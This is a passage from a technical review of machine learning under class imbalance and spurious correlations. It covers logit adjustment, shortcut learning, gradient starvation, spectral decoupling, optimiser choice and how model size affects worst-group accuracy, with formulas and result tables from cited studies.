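By the same reasoning, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class frequencies in the correction with the model's average predictions, which measure how strongly the model actually favours each class. The change improved six existing methods by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT, and six by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

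When imbalance is extreme, no correction makes up for missing examples. Zhu and colleagues made a data set from LVIS, a collection of labelled objects, with class sizes ranging from 1 to 50,550. Generalised balanced softmax raised accuracy on its rare classes only from 0.3% to 3.3%.

### The cost depends on the class frequencies in use

Nearly every gain on rare classes in these tests came with a loss on common ones. On ImageNet-LT, generalised balanced softmax lowered accuracy on common classes from 66.0% to 61.1%. The average over classes still rose because the test set has 50 images of each class. If classes were as common in the test set as in the training set, overall accuracy could fall, as it did in the example of the two bell-shaped classes.

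The corrected probabilities also refer to a world with balanced classes. The image with a 92% score for the minority still has only a 10% chance of belonging to it if the classes occur at 99 to 1. Someone who uses the score to decide whether to investigate a payment for fraud would be badly misled. The general correction shifts each logit by the log of the ratio between the frequency in use, $\pi_k^{\text{use}}$, and the frequency in training:

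$$z_k + \log\frac{\pi_k^{\text{use}}}{\pi_k}$$

At 9 to 1 in use, the same image has a 55% chance of belonging to the minority.

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that logit adjustment is unbiased only if the model reproduces the true class probabilities of the training distribution. The model must at least be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Networks trained until they fit their data perfectly are often overconfident, and the adjustment then changes too few of their predictions.

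If the class frequencies in use are unknown, engineers can estimate them from unlabelled data. Kimura and Hino describe a method by Lipton and colleagues (2018) that uses a classifier's known error rates and its predictions on new inputs. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of two classes and labels 26% of new inputs as the minority class. If the true minority share is $p$, then $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.26$, so $p$ is 20%. The estimate becomes unreliable when the classifier can hardly distinguish the classes or almost never predicts the minority.

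All these corrections assume that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption is weakest for rare classes. A handful of examples covers little of a class's real variety, so test images can differ widely from the training images. A constant or factor per class cannot correct that, because it adjusts every image's score for a class in the same way.

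## How easy features stop harder ones from being learned

Even with a correction for each class, a model trained on Waterbirds can rely on the background when it could have used the bird. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a spurious feature that is easy to learn and neglects a core feature that is harder to learn. Researchers attribute much of it to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions.

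### One step in a linear model

A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let

$$\mathbf{x} = (b_c\, y,\; b_s\, a)$$

The first number is the core feature, which always has the sign of the label. The second is the spurious feature, where $a$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with $y$ with probability $p$. The strengths $b_c$ and $b_s$ set how large each feature is in the input. Start a linear model at zero weights and take one gradient step on the squared loss $\tfrac12(y-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$. The weights become

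$$\mathbf{w} = \eta\,\big(b_c,\; b_s(2p-1)\big)$$

The factor $2p-1$ appears because the minority examples, where $a=-y$, cancel part of the majority's effect on the spurious weight. The signed margin $y(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$ is negative when an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary. For a minority example, it is now

$$\eta\,\big[\,b_c^2 - b_s^2(2p-1)\,\big]$$

Each strength is squared because it affects both the weight and the input that the weight multiplies.

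With $b_c=1$, $b_s=2$ and $p=0.95$, the bracket is $1-4\times0.9=-2.6$ for minority examples, so the step pushes all of them to the wrong side. For majority examples, the bracket is $+4.6$. At these feature strengths, this happens whenever $p$ is above 0.625, so a fairly weak correlation is enough. If the two features were equally strong, the minority's margin could not become negative at any $p$.

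In this model, the harm is temporary as long as the training data contain some minority examples. The core feature predicts every label, so the only weights with zero loss are $(1, 0)$, which ignore the spurious feature. With very small steps, and with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the majority's margin reaches 0.9 of its final value at time 0.6. Minority examples are misclassified until time 2.9, and their margin reaches 0.9 only at time 17.6. If $p=1$, there are no minority examples, and the weights converge to $(0.2, 0.4)$, which misclassify every input where the features disagree.

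In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive the same condition for very wide networks trained with cross-entropy. When it holds, the expected margin on minority examples is negative for some time after training starts. Their proof assumes that separate parameters process the core and spurious features, which real networks do not guarantee. They also separated the birds from the backgrounds in Waterbirds photographs and tracked a ResNet50's response to each on its own. For landbirds on land, the response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

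### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy adds a further obstacle. With two classes, an example with signed margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The magnitude of the logistic loss gradient falls from 0.5 at margin $m=0$ to 0.0067 at $m=5$, a factor of about 75. Once a network confidently classifies a waterbird by the water behind it, the photograph provides almost no gradient for learning the bird's shape. Only the minority examples still provide a strong gradient, and an overparameterised network can memorise them instead of learning the shape.

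In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in which frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. They also show that the effects of frequency and strength on learning speed multiply. In a small network where each class consists of one repeated input, the network reaches a given confidence about 18 times sooner on a class that is nine times as common as another and has inputs twice as large.

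Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. They study very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters during training, so that $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \Phi\theta$. Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ lists the logits for all training examples and $\theta$ is the change in the parameters since the start. Multiplying each row of $\Phi$ by its example's label and taking the singular value decomposition gives

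$$Y\Phi = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the features, the singular value $s_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $U_{ij}$ is the weight of that feature in example $i$. The network's response to the features is $\mathbf{z} = SV^\top\theta$. Let $z_j^*$ be the response to feature $j$ at the end of training with a small L2 penalty. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

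This definition means that strengthening one feature makes the trained network use the other less. It concerns the final solution, so it describes a lasting reduction and not only a delay in learning.

The theorem covers two features that overlap slightly across two examples, or two blocks of examples. The first feature has weight $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$ in the first example and $\delta$ in the second. The second feature has weight $-\delta$ in the first example and $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$ in the second.

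If $s_1 > s_2$, then $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2)<0$, so the stronger feature starves the weaker one: the response to the second feature falls as the first gets stronger. When $\delta=0$, each feature belongs to its own example and there is no starvation. The derivation's approximations require a small $\delta$ and a weak penalty. In a numerical check with a much larger overlap, $\delta=0.6$, Pezeshki and colleagues found that the response to the second feature still fell as they raised the strength of the first.

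In another example, a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents, a standard test known as two moons. When no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. Moving the points slightly apart leaves a gap of 0.1, wide enough for a straight line to fit through. The network then uses only the horizontal position and puts an almost straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training, L2 regularisation, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary.

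This is compatible with the preference for large margins described earlier. For a neural network, that preference concerns distances between the network's internal representations. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the margin can be large there even when it is small between the original inputs.

### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the logits:

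$$L = \sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2$$

A network can lower the loss on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning another one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the logits of every other example that has it, which increases the penalty.

If the network is flexible enough to set each logit separately, every example settles at the same margin $m$, where $1/(1+e^m)=\lambda m$. For $\lambda=0.01$, $m$ is about 3.4. In the linear model above, majority and minority examples can have equal margins only if the spurious weight is zero, so the penalty favours the core feature. A network that can memorise individual examples could also equalise the margins by memorising, so this argument does not guarantee that it learns the core feature.

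Pezeshki and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The figures are percent accuracy.

| Test | Cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original images | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels altered to cause errors | 30.1 | 67.7 |
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 23.7 | 68.4 |
| CelebA, average | 94.6 | 91.6 |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4 | 83.2 |

The CIFAR-10 result supports the theory most directly, because the inputs became harder to push across the decision boundary and accuracy on the original images did not fall.

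The coloured digits are weaker evidence, because an ideal learner would also prefer colour on the training data, with no starvation involved. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but 25% of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can predict at most 75% of them. Colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Nothing in the training set indicates that shape is the feature to trust, and Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test environment, as is usual for this dataset. Their network still learned colour. On blank coloured images it was wrong as often as the ordinary network but less confident, so the digit's shape could override the colour when both were present.

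The CelebA experiment used a version of the penalty that pulls the logits towards a separate target for each class, with four settings tuned for the highest worst-group accuracy. The classes are imbalanced by more than 5 to 1, so part of the large gain may come from rebalancing them.

### Adam and gradient descent on spurious features

Gradient descent favours strong features from the first step, so another optimiser might learn the weak ones too. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can do so in a two-layer network. In the paper's data, one class forms a cluster on the left of a plane. The other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it, and the best boundary between the classes is bent.

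Under gradient descent, every hidden unit ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a vertical line and a point's vertical position doesn't affect its predicted class. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, moves both coordinates of a unit by equal amounts. Units that favour the right-hand class then turn towards the diagonals, and the boundary bends. Under further conditions on the clusters, the bent boundary makes fewer errors.

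The theorems assume unlimited data and a linear loss, under which every example has the same influence however well the network already classifies it. Gradient starvation does not explain this result, because it requires the gradients from well-classified examples to fade. The update rule alone can produce a preference for simple boundaries. With cross-entropy and a finite sample, Adam still learned a more strongly bent boundary, but test accuracy improved by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

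Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent was larger when a spurious feature reversed. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red patch on one class and a green patch on the other. After they swapped the colours, accuracy was 66.6% with stochastic gradient descent and 86% with Adam. They also compared the two optimizers on four datasets with known minority groups. One of these, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious feature. The average in this table gives each group equal weight.

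| Dataset | Average, gradient descent | Average, Adam | Worst group, gradient descent | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 | 69.6 |

The differences on the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, gradient descent was also nearly 11 points worse on average, so it may have trained the language model poorly. On the text datasets, gradient descent was tried with only one learning rate, while Adam was tried with two. MultiNLI is better evidence that Adam reduces reliance on shortcuts, because worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher with Adam while average accuracy hardly changed.

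A test on artificial yes-or-no features compared Adam and gradient descent at similar training loss, to remove the effect of their different training speeds. Adam reached 97.9% test accuracy and gradient descent 89.6%, but the gap was only 2 to 3 percentage points with three other ways of setting the initial weights. Both optimisers learned the spurious feature early. Adam then largely unlearned it while learning the core feature, whereas gradient descent retained it.

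Adam does not remove the problem. In another test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit agreed with the label 95% of the time, while the vehicle always agreed with it. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on data with balanced groups raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, so both networks had learned more about vehicles than their original predictions showed.

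It is not clear why Adam helped here but failed on the two moons. A straight line separates the moons perfectly, so a model can fit the training labels without a second feature. The coloured patches also predict their labels perfectly, yet models trained with Adam still made more use of the digits. The results support trying Adam when a spurious feature is likely, particularly on text, but they do not show that gradient descent is the main cause of shortcut learning.

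### The role of the activation function

Some of the preference for simple functions exists before training starts. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies finding that networks with random weights already tend to represent simple functions, and traces much of this tendency to the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. ReLU, a common choice, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

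To test the idea, they let an algorithm design the activation function, which they represent as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a new network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the points to improve validation accuracy. Each round uses new initial weights, so the function has to work for more than one network.

One experiment used collages that combine a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. During training, both parts predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with an activation function designed for the photographs relied on them more, even with the same training images and optimiser, so the preference for digits depended partly on the architecture.

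After enough training steps, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, so Teney and colleagues conclude that training dynamics matter too. The method also needs validation images in which only the desired part predicts the label, so an engineer must already know which feature to protect.

### How more data can change the rule

The accounts so far concern what happens during training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead predict which feature a network will use from the number of training examples. They treat learning as an attempt to describe all the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description first states a rule, then supplies the extra information needed to recover each label from the rule's predictions. For a rule $q$ and $N$ examples, the expected total is

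$$C(q) + N\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $C(q)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule. The second part is the cross-entropy loss added up over the data. A shortcut is cheap to state but leaves more errors to pay for on every example. The core feature gives the shorter total once

$$N > \frac{C_{\text{core}} - C_{\text{shortcut}}}{\ell_{\text{shortcut}} - \ell_{\text{core}}}$$

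where $\ell$ is the average number of bits per label.

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, while the core rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. With calibrated probabilities, encoding each label then takes 0.47 bits using the shortcut and 0.08 bits using the core rule, so the core rule gives a shorter total description above about 4,900 examples. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, this threshold rises to about 9,200. More data can therefore help even if the proportion of minority examples stays the same, and making the shortcut less reliable reduces the amount needed.

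A rule's complexity is hard to measure. Marty and colleagues train networks on growing datasets in which only one feature predicts the label, then add up how much worse each network predicts the next examples than the final network does. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Because the measure depends on the network, it gives only a limited explanation of why a feature is easy. They can still use it to make a real prediction about what happens when features compete, because they measure each feature separately before testing them together.

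The experiments used handwritten digits with added colours and small watermarks, and varied how reliable and how complex the features were. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, whereas real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point. It also covers only rules that use separate features, and natural photographs may not divide into features this way.

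### When the shortcut saturates

Fading gradients can also favour the minority examples. When the majority examples have almost no loss left, the minority can provide most of the remaining gradient. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) call this state shortcut saturation and report that it can help a network find the true rule.

The experiment used small transformers trained on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. The experiment varied the share of training lists in which the two agree. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information about the label. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on all 2,048 test lists, and a run counted as a success if the network at some point classified all of them correctly. Each figure is the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

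| Network | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Greater imbalance kept one-layer networks relying on the shortcut but helped two-layer networks stop relying on it. In successful runs at 90% agreement, accuracy on the minority examples first fell towards zero, then rose to 100%.

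At the end of training with 90% agreement, the minority gradient was 8.8 times as long as the majority gradient in one-layer, one-head networks and 16.8 times as long in two-layer, two-head networks. These figures appear to compare average gradients within each group. If so, the groups contribute equally at a ratio of 9, because the majority has nine times as many examples. The one-layer gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they almost cancelled and training stalled. In the two-layer networks, the minority's total contribution was nearly twice the majority's, though the ratio varied widely between runs. Chou and Hoang note that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

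In this task, the shortcut may also have helped partly because it taught the network part of the solution. Both the shortcut and the true rule require telling odd numbers from even ones. In the successful two-layer networks, the internal signal for odd and even was already strong when attention to the largest number peaked. Learning to recognise water gives a network no comparable help in recognising a waterbird.

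The effect of imbalance appeared in all four tasks, but the effect of depth did not appear in all of them. In a version where the label is the remainder after dividing the sum by 3 and the shortcut is the same remainder for the largest number, the best one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%. Success was often temporary. With stronger regularisation, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% agreement reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later lost it. These results show that balancing the groups does not always make the true rule easier to learn, but they do not justify adding spurious correlations to real data.

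### When a preference for simple rules helps

A preference for simple rules is useful when the easiest predictive feature in the training data is also reliable once the model is in use. Gradient starvation then keeps the network from learning weaker features that might only fit chance patterns in the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues describe it as a form of regularisation in this case. Weakening it can reduce accuracy. On CelebA, for example, spectral decoupling lowered average accuracy by 3 points.

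The shape of the true function matters too, even without distribution shift. On four standard image classification datasets, Teney and colleagues found that the activation functions they designed were hardly better than ReLU. A search that started from ReLU produced a smooth version of it that engineers already use. On 22 arithmetic tasks, where a small change in the input can change the answer completely, ReLU averaged 19.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a single activation function designed for all of them. The best level of complexity varied across 16 tabular datasets.

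A simple rule can also protect a model from a complex spurious feature. In one test by Marty and colleagues, each training environment had its own set of watermarks. A network could predict the labels better by using the watermarks to identify the environment, but it first had to learn many arbitrary patterns. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the shape of the digit. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would fail in a new environment. More watermark patterns delayed the switch. More data therefore helps when the spurious feature is simpler than the core feature, but can hurt when the spurious feature is more complex and predicts the training labels better.

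## Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing a model's size often harms minority groups when training gives small groups extra weight. They reweighted the loss so that all four groups counted equally, then varied the size of the model. Extra size need not cause this harm, because a larger model has more ways to fit its training data, including ways that use the core feature.

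The CelebA experiments used ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, turned its output into up to 10,000 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those features.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
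| CelebA | Wide enough to fit all training examples | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error fell on both datasets as the models grew. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they classified every training example in those groups correctly.

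Under plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Making the model larger therefore mostly cancelled the benefit of the extra weight on minority groups, much as long training weakens the effect of class weights.

### Memorising the exceptions

To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset of 3,000 examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time. Each example has 100 core numbers, scattered around $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, and 100 spurious numbers, scattered around $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the attribute. The core numbers have a variance of 100 and the spurious numbers a variance of 1.

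The average of an example's core numbers has a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The average of the spurious numbers almost never has the wrong sign for the attribute. To fit every training example, a model that uses only the core numbers must therefore memorise about 480 of them, while a model that uses only the spurious numbers must memorise the 300 minority examples. Memorising an example means fitting it through its own random noise, which does not help with new examples.

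The largest models had a worst-group test error of about 55% but did very well on the majority. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. Such a model cannot memorise many examples, so if it relied on the spurious numbers, it would make errors on the heavily weighted minority.

The harm depends on both a large majority and a spurious feature that is more informative than the core feature. With groups of equal size, a model that used only the spurious numbers would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and large models did better on the worst group than any small one. If the spurious numbers are as noisy as the core numbers, using them alone means memorising about 680 examples, again more than 480. In the simulations, small models beat large ones only when the spurious numbers were at least as informative as the core numbers. These counts are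 a rough guide, since a real model can combine both kinds of feature.

### The cost of memorising in a linear model

A linear model makes the cost of memorising exact. Give each input one core number, one spurious number and a long list of noise values that carry no information about the label. With enough noise values, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma^2$. Training leads to the maximum-margin boundary, which is also the boundary of the smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 for its correct class:

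$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \|\mathbf{w}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

Adding a suitable multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's weights raises that example's score by $c$. This increases the squared norm of the weights by $c^2/\sigma^2$ and barely changes the scores of other examples.

Suppose the spurious number is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, while the core number has a noise variance of 1. A weight of 1 on the spurious number gives majority examples a score of 1 and minority examples a score of $-1$. Each minority example then needs another 2, so the squared norm is

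$$\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 = 1 + \frac{4\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. A model that uses only the core number has to correct examples in every group. With the best choice of core weight, its squared norm is about $0.46\,n/\sigma^2$ if the number of examples $n$ is large compared with $\sigma^2$. The spurious solution is therefore smaller when the minority makes up less than about 12% of the data.

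Sagawa and colleagues prove a result that also covers solutions using both features, but under stricter conditions. The minority must make up at most one example in 2,001 and contain at least 100 examples, the spurious feature must be almost free of noise, and memorising examples must require large weights. With enough noise values, worst-group error is at least two thirds. Without any noise values, weighted training on unlimited data can keep it below a quarter.

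This argument assumes that the core feature is noisy. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a core feature can instead be accurate but complex, as in many cases of shortcut learning, and they leave open how model size affects the result in that case.

### Discarding most of the majority

If a model favours the spurious feature because using the core feature would mean memorising too many majority examples, removing some of those examples should help. Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. Suppose this leaves 300 majority examples alongside the 300 minority examples in the synthetic data. A model that uses the spurious numbers must still memorise 300 examples, but one that uses the core numbers now has to memorise only about 95. Giving the minority extra weight cannot change how many examples must be memorised, because the model still has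 to fit all the same examples.

Subsampling kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Larger models then did better both on average and on the worst group. These are the test errors on CelebA:

| Training | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain ERM | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Smallest model, groups weighted equally | 11.3% | 25.6% |
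| Large model, subsampled data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Subsampling gave more than twice the average error of plain ERM. The small weighted model used all the data and had almost the same average error as subsampling, so much of the increase probably comes from treating the groups equally rather than from having fewer examples.

Strong L2 regularisation is an alternative to discarding data. A penalty large enough to stop large weighted models from fitting every training example lowered their worst-group error on all three datasets but raised their average error. On CelebA, a small model still did best among the strongly regularised weighted models. Plain ERM still did poorly on the worst group with the penalty.

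Subsampling by group requires group labels. Engineers who have only class labels can balance the classes instead, but this can hurt the group the model already does worst on. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) shows why on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1. Cutting the landbirds to match leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water, and worst-group accuracy falls. On CelebA, the same procedure keeps every blond man, and worst-group accuracy rises.

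Oversampling the smaller class, or giving it more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on CelebA and CivilComments, probably because the networks overfitted the few minority examples in that class. LaBonte and colleagues got their best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding part of the larger class and oversampling the smaller one.

### How regularisation and width affect the spurious feature

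Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure reliance on a spurious feature under plain ERM. They replace the core part of an input with the core part of an unrelated input, then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

$$C = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_{\text{core}},\, x_{\text{spu}}),\; y\big)$$

For example, if a model's output favours "boat" when the image shows a truck on a background taken from a photograph of a boat, the background must be the cause.

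Ordinary linear regression, with more examples than inputs and no penalty, has an expected $C$ of zero when the label depends only on the core feature, apart from random noise. An L2 penalty changes this. Take one core and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and with correlation $\alpha$, and a label equal to the core feature plus noise. With an effective penalty $\tau$, their formula corresponds to the weights

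$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\tau-\alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}$$

At $\alpha=0.9$, the core and spurious weights are 1 and 0 without a penalty, 0.82 and 0.15 at $\tau=0.05$, and 0.50 and 0.31 at $\tau=0.44$. The penalty applies to squared weights, so two moderate weights on correlated features incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. Under stronger penalties, $C$ falls because all outputs shrink, but the spurious weight keeps growing relative to the core weight.

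Tuning the penalty for average performance does not avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where $C$ is positive and still rising. The spurious feature improves predictions on test data with the same correlation as the training data.

A very wide model behaves as if it had a penalty even when it has none. If a random-features model has many more features than training examples, its predictions nearly match those of linear regression with the penalty

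$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{D}{a}\left(\frac{b}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the number of random features and $\lambda$ the actual penalty. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. With $\lambda=0$, the term $b/n$ remains. In their experiments, a common activation function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clear spurious correlation, while a nearly linear one gave about 0.005 and almost none.

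In the proof, the nonlinear part acts as if each training example had its own direction, much like the noise vectors in Sagawa's linear model. Without an actual penalty, the formula does not contain $p$, so adding features to a model that is already very wide hardly changes its reliance on the spurious feature.

These results are consistent with the benefit of strong regularisation on CelebA and Waterbirds. In those experiments, the loss gave minority groups extra weight, and the penalty kept the model from reducing that loss by memorising training examples. Plain ERM, by contrast, gives these groups little weight.

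### When fitting every example rules out invariance

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no training method, whatever its loss or algorithm, can make a large model ignore the spurious feature while also fitting every training example with a margin.

Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input is the label times $\boldsymbol\mu_c+\theta\boldsymbol\mu_s$, plus noise, where $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ is the core direction and $\boldsymbol\mu_s$ the spurious one. The strength $\theta$ of the spurious signal is 1 in the first environment and might be 0 in the second. A classifier's robust error is its highest error for any $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. For a linear classifier $\mathbf{w}$, the error at a given $\theta$ is

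$$Q\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\mu_c + \theta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\mu_s}{\sigma\|\mathbf{w}\|}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$ and $\sigma$ is the noise level. If the classifier's response to the spurious direction is at least as large as its response to the core direction, the error at $\theta=-1$ is at least 50%.

When there are many more input features than training examples, the examples are nearly at right angles to each other. A classifier then fits an example with a margin mainly by including that example in its weights. Each example included from the first environment also adds some of the spurious direction to the weights, and examples from the second environment cannot cancel it when their $\theta$ is 0. An invariant classifier, which ignores the spurious direction, would have to give the first environment's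 examples almost no total weight, so it could not fit all of them with a margin.

Wald and colleagues prove that, for suitable signal strengths, any method that fits all the training data with a given positive margin has a robust error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. This holds even if the method is given the environment each example came from. Invariant classifiers that fit all the training data exist in this setting, but the data do not contain enough information to identify them.

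A method that does not have to fit every training example can succeed on the same data. It trains one classifier for each of the two environments on half the examples, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the classifiers. The second stage sets only two numbers, so it cannot memorise examples. It also requires positive examples to receive the same average score in both environments, which removes most of the spurious direction from the combined classifier.

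The theorem concerns linear classifiers, and some cases require the spurious signal to be much stronger than the core signal, so it does not show that every network that fits its training data must rely on spurious features. Wald and colleagues did find a similar pattern on Waterbirds when they added a penalty on the difference in false-negative rates between land and water backgrounds. The penalty reduced the difference in small models but stopped working at about 1,000 random features, when the models began to fit all the training data. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20% regardless of model size.

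### Model size under plain ERM

Increasing model size does less harm under plain ERM, which engineers often use when they have no group labels. Pham, Chan and colleagues varied the depth and width of several image and language networks in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). Networks trained from scratch did not get worse on the worst group as they grew. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, with no clear change on CelebA. This is consistent with Sagawa's results, because small models trained by plain ERM already do badly on the worst group, so their accuracy there has little room to fall.

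Theoretical results are mixed. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studies two groups with the same distribution of inputs but different rules relating inputs to outputs. In regression with random features, adding features beyond the number needed to fit the data lowered the minority's error or left it unchanged. In classification, larger models helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was below 90 degrees and hurt it when the angle was above 90 degrees. Subsampling, which means discarding majority examples, helped most when the rules differed greatly. When the rules were similar, it made very large models slightly worse, because those examples were still useful for learning the minority's rule.

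Error on a minority can also rise and then fall as a model grows. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear model with random projections, in which some inputs vary only within the minority. The minority's error can peak at particular model sizes, including near the point where the model has as many parameters as training examples. Beyond the peaks the error levels off, sometimes above the majority's, so a gap can remain however large the model gets. Comparing only two sizes can therefore suggest that size helps or that it hurts, depending on where they lie relative to a peak.

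### Pretrained networks

For pretrained networks, the effect of size depends heavily on the fine-tuning procedure. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without stopping training early. When they balanced the classes with a suitable method, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 percentage points among networks that fitted all the training data and 40 points among those that did not. When the classes were unbalanced or the balancing method was unsuitable, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the networks grew, most severely on the CivilComments dataset.

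Sagawa's account may explain the gains. If pretraining makes the core feature easier to read from the input, a network has to memorise fewer examples when it uses that feature. LaBonte and colleagues also suggest that how informative the two features are relative to each other may matter, but they do not fully explain why the datasets differ.

Two studies from 2026 found no reliable benefit from increasing model size alone. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares four sizes of ResNet on seven datasets. Larger networks performed slightly better overall but not consistently better on the worst group.

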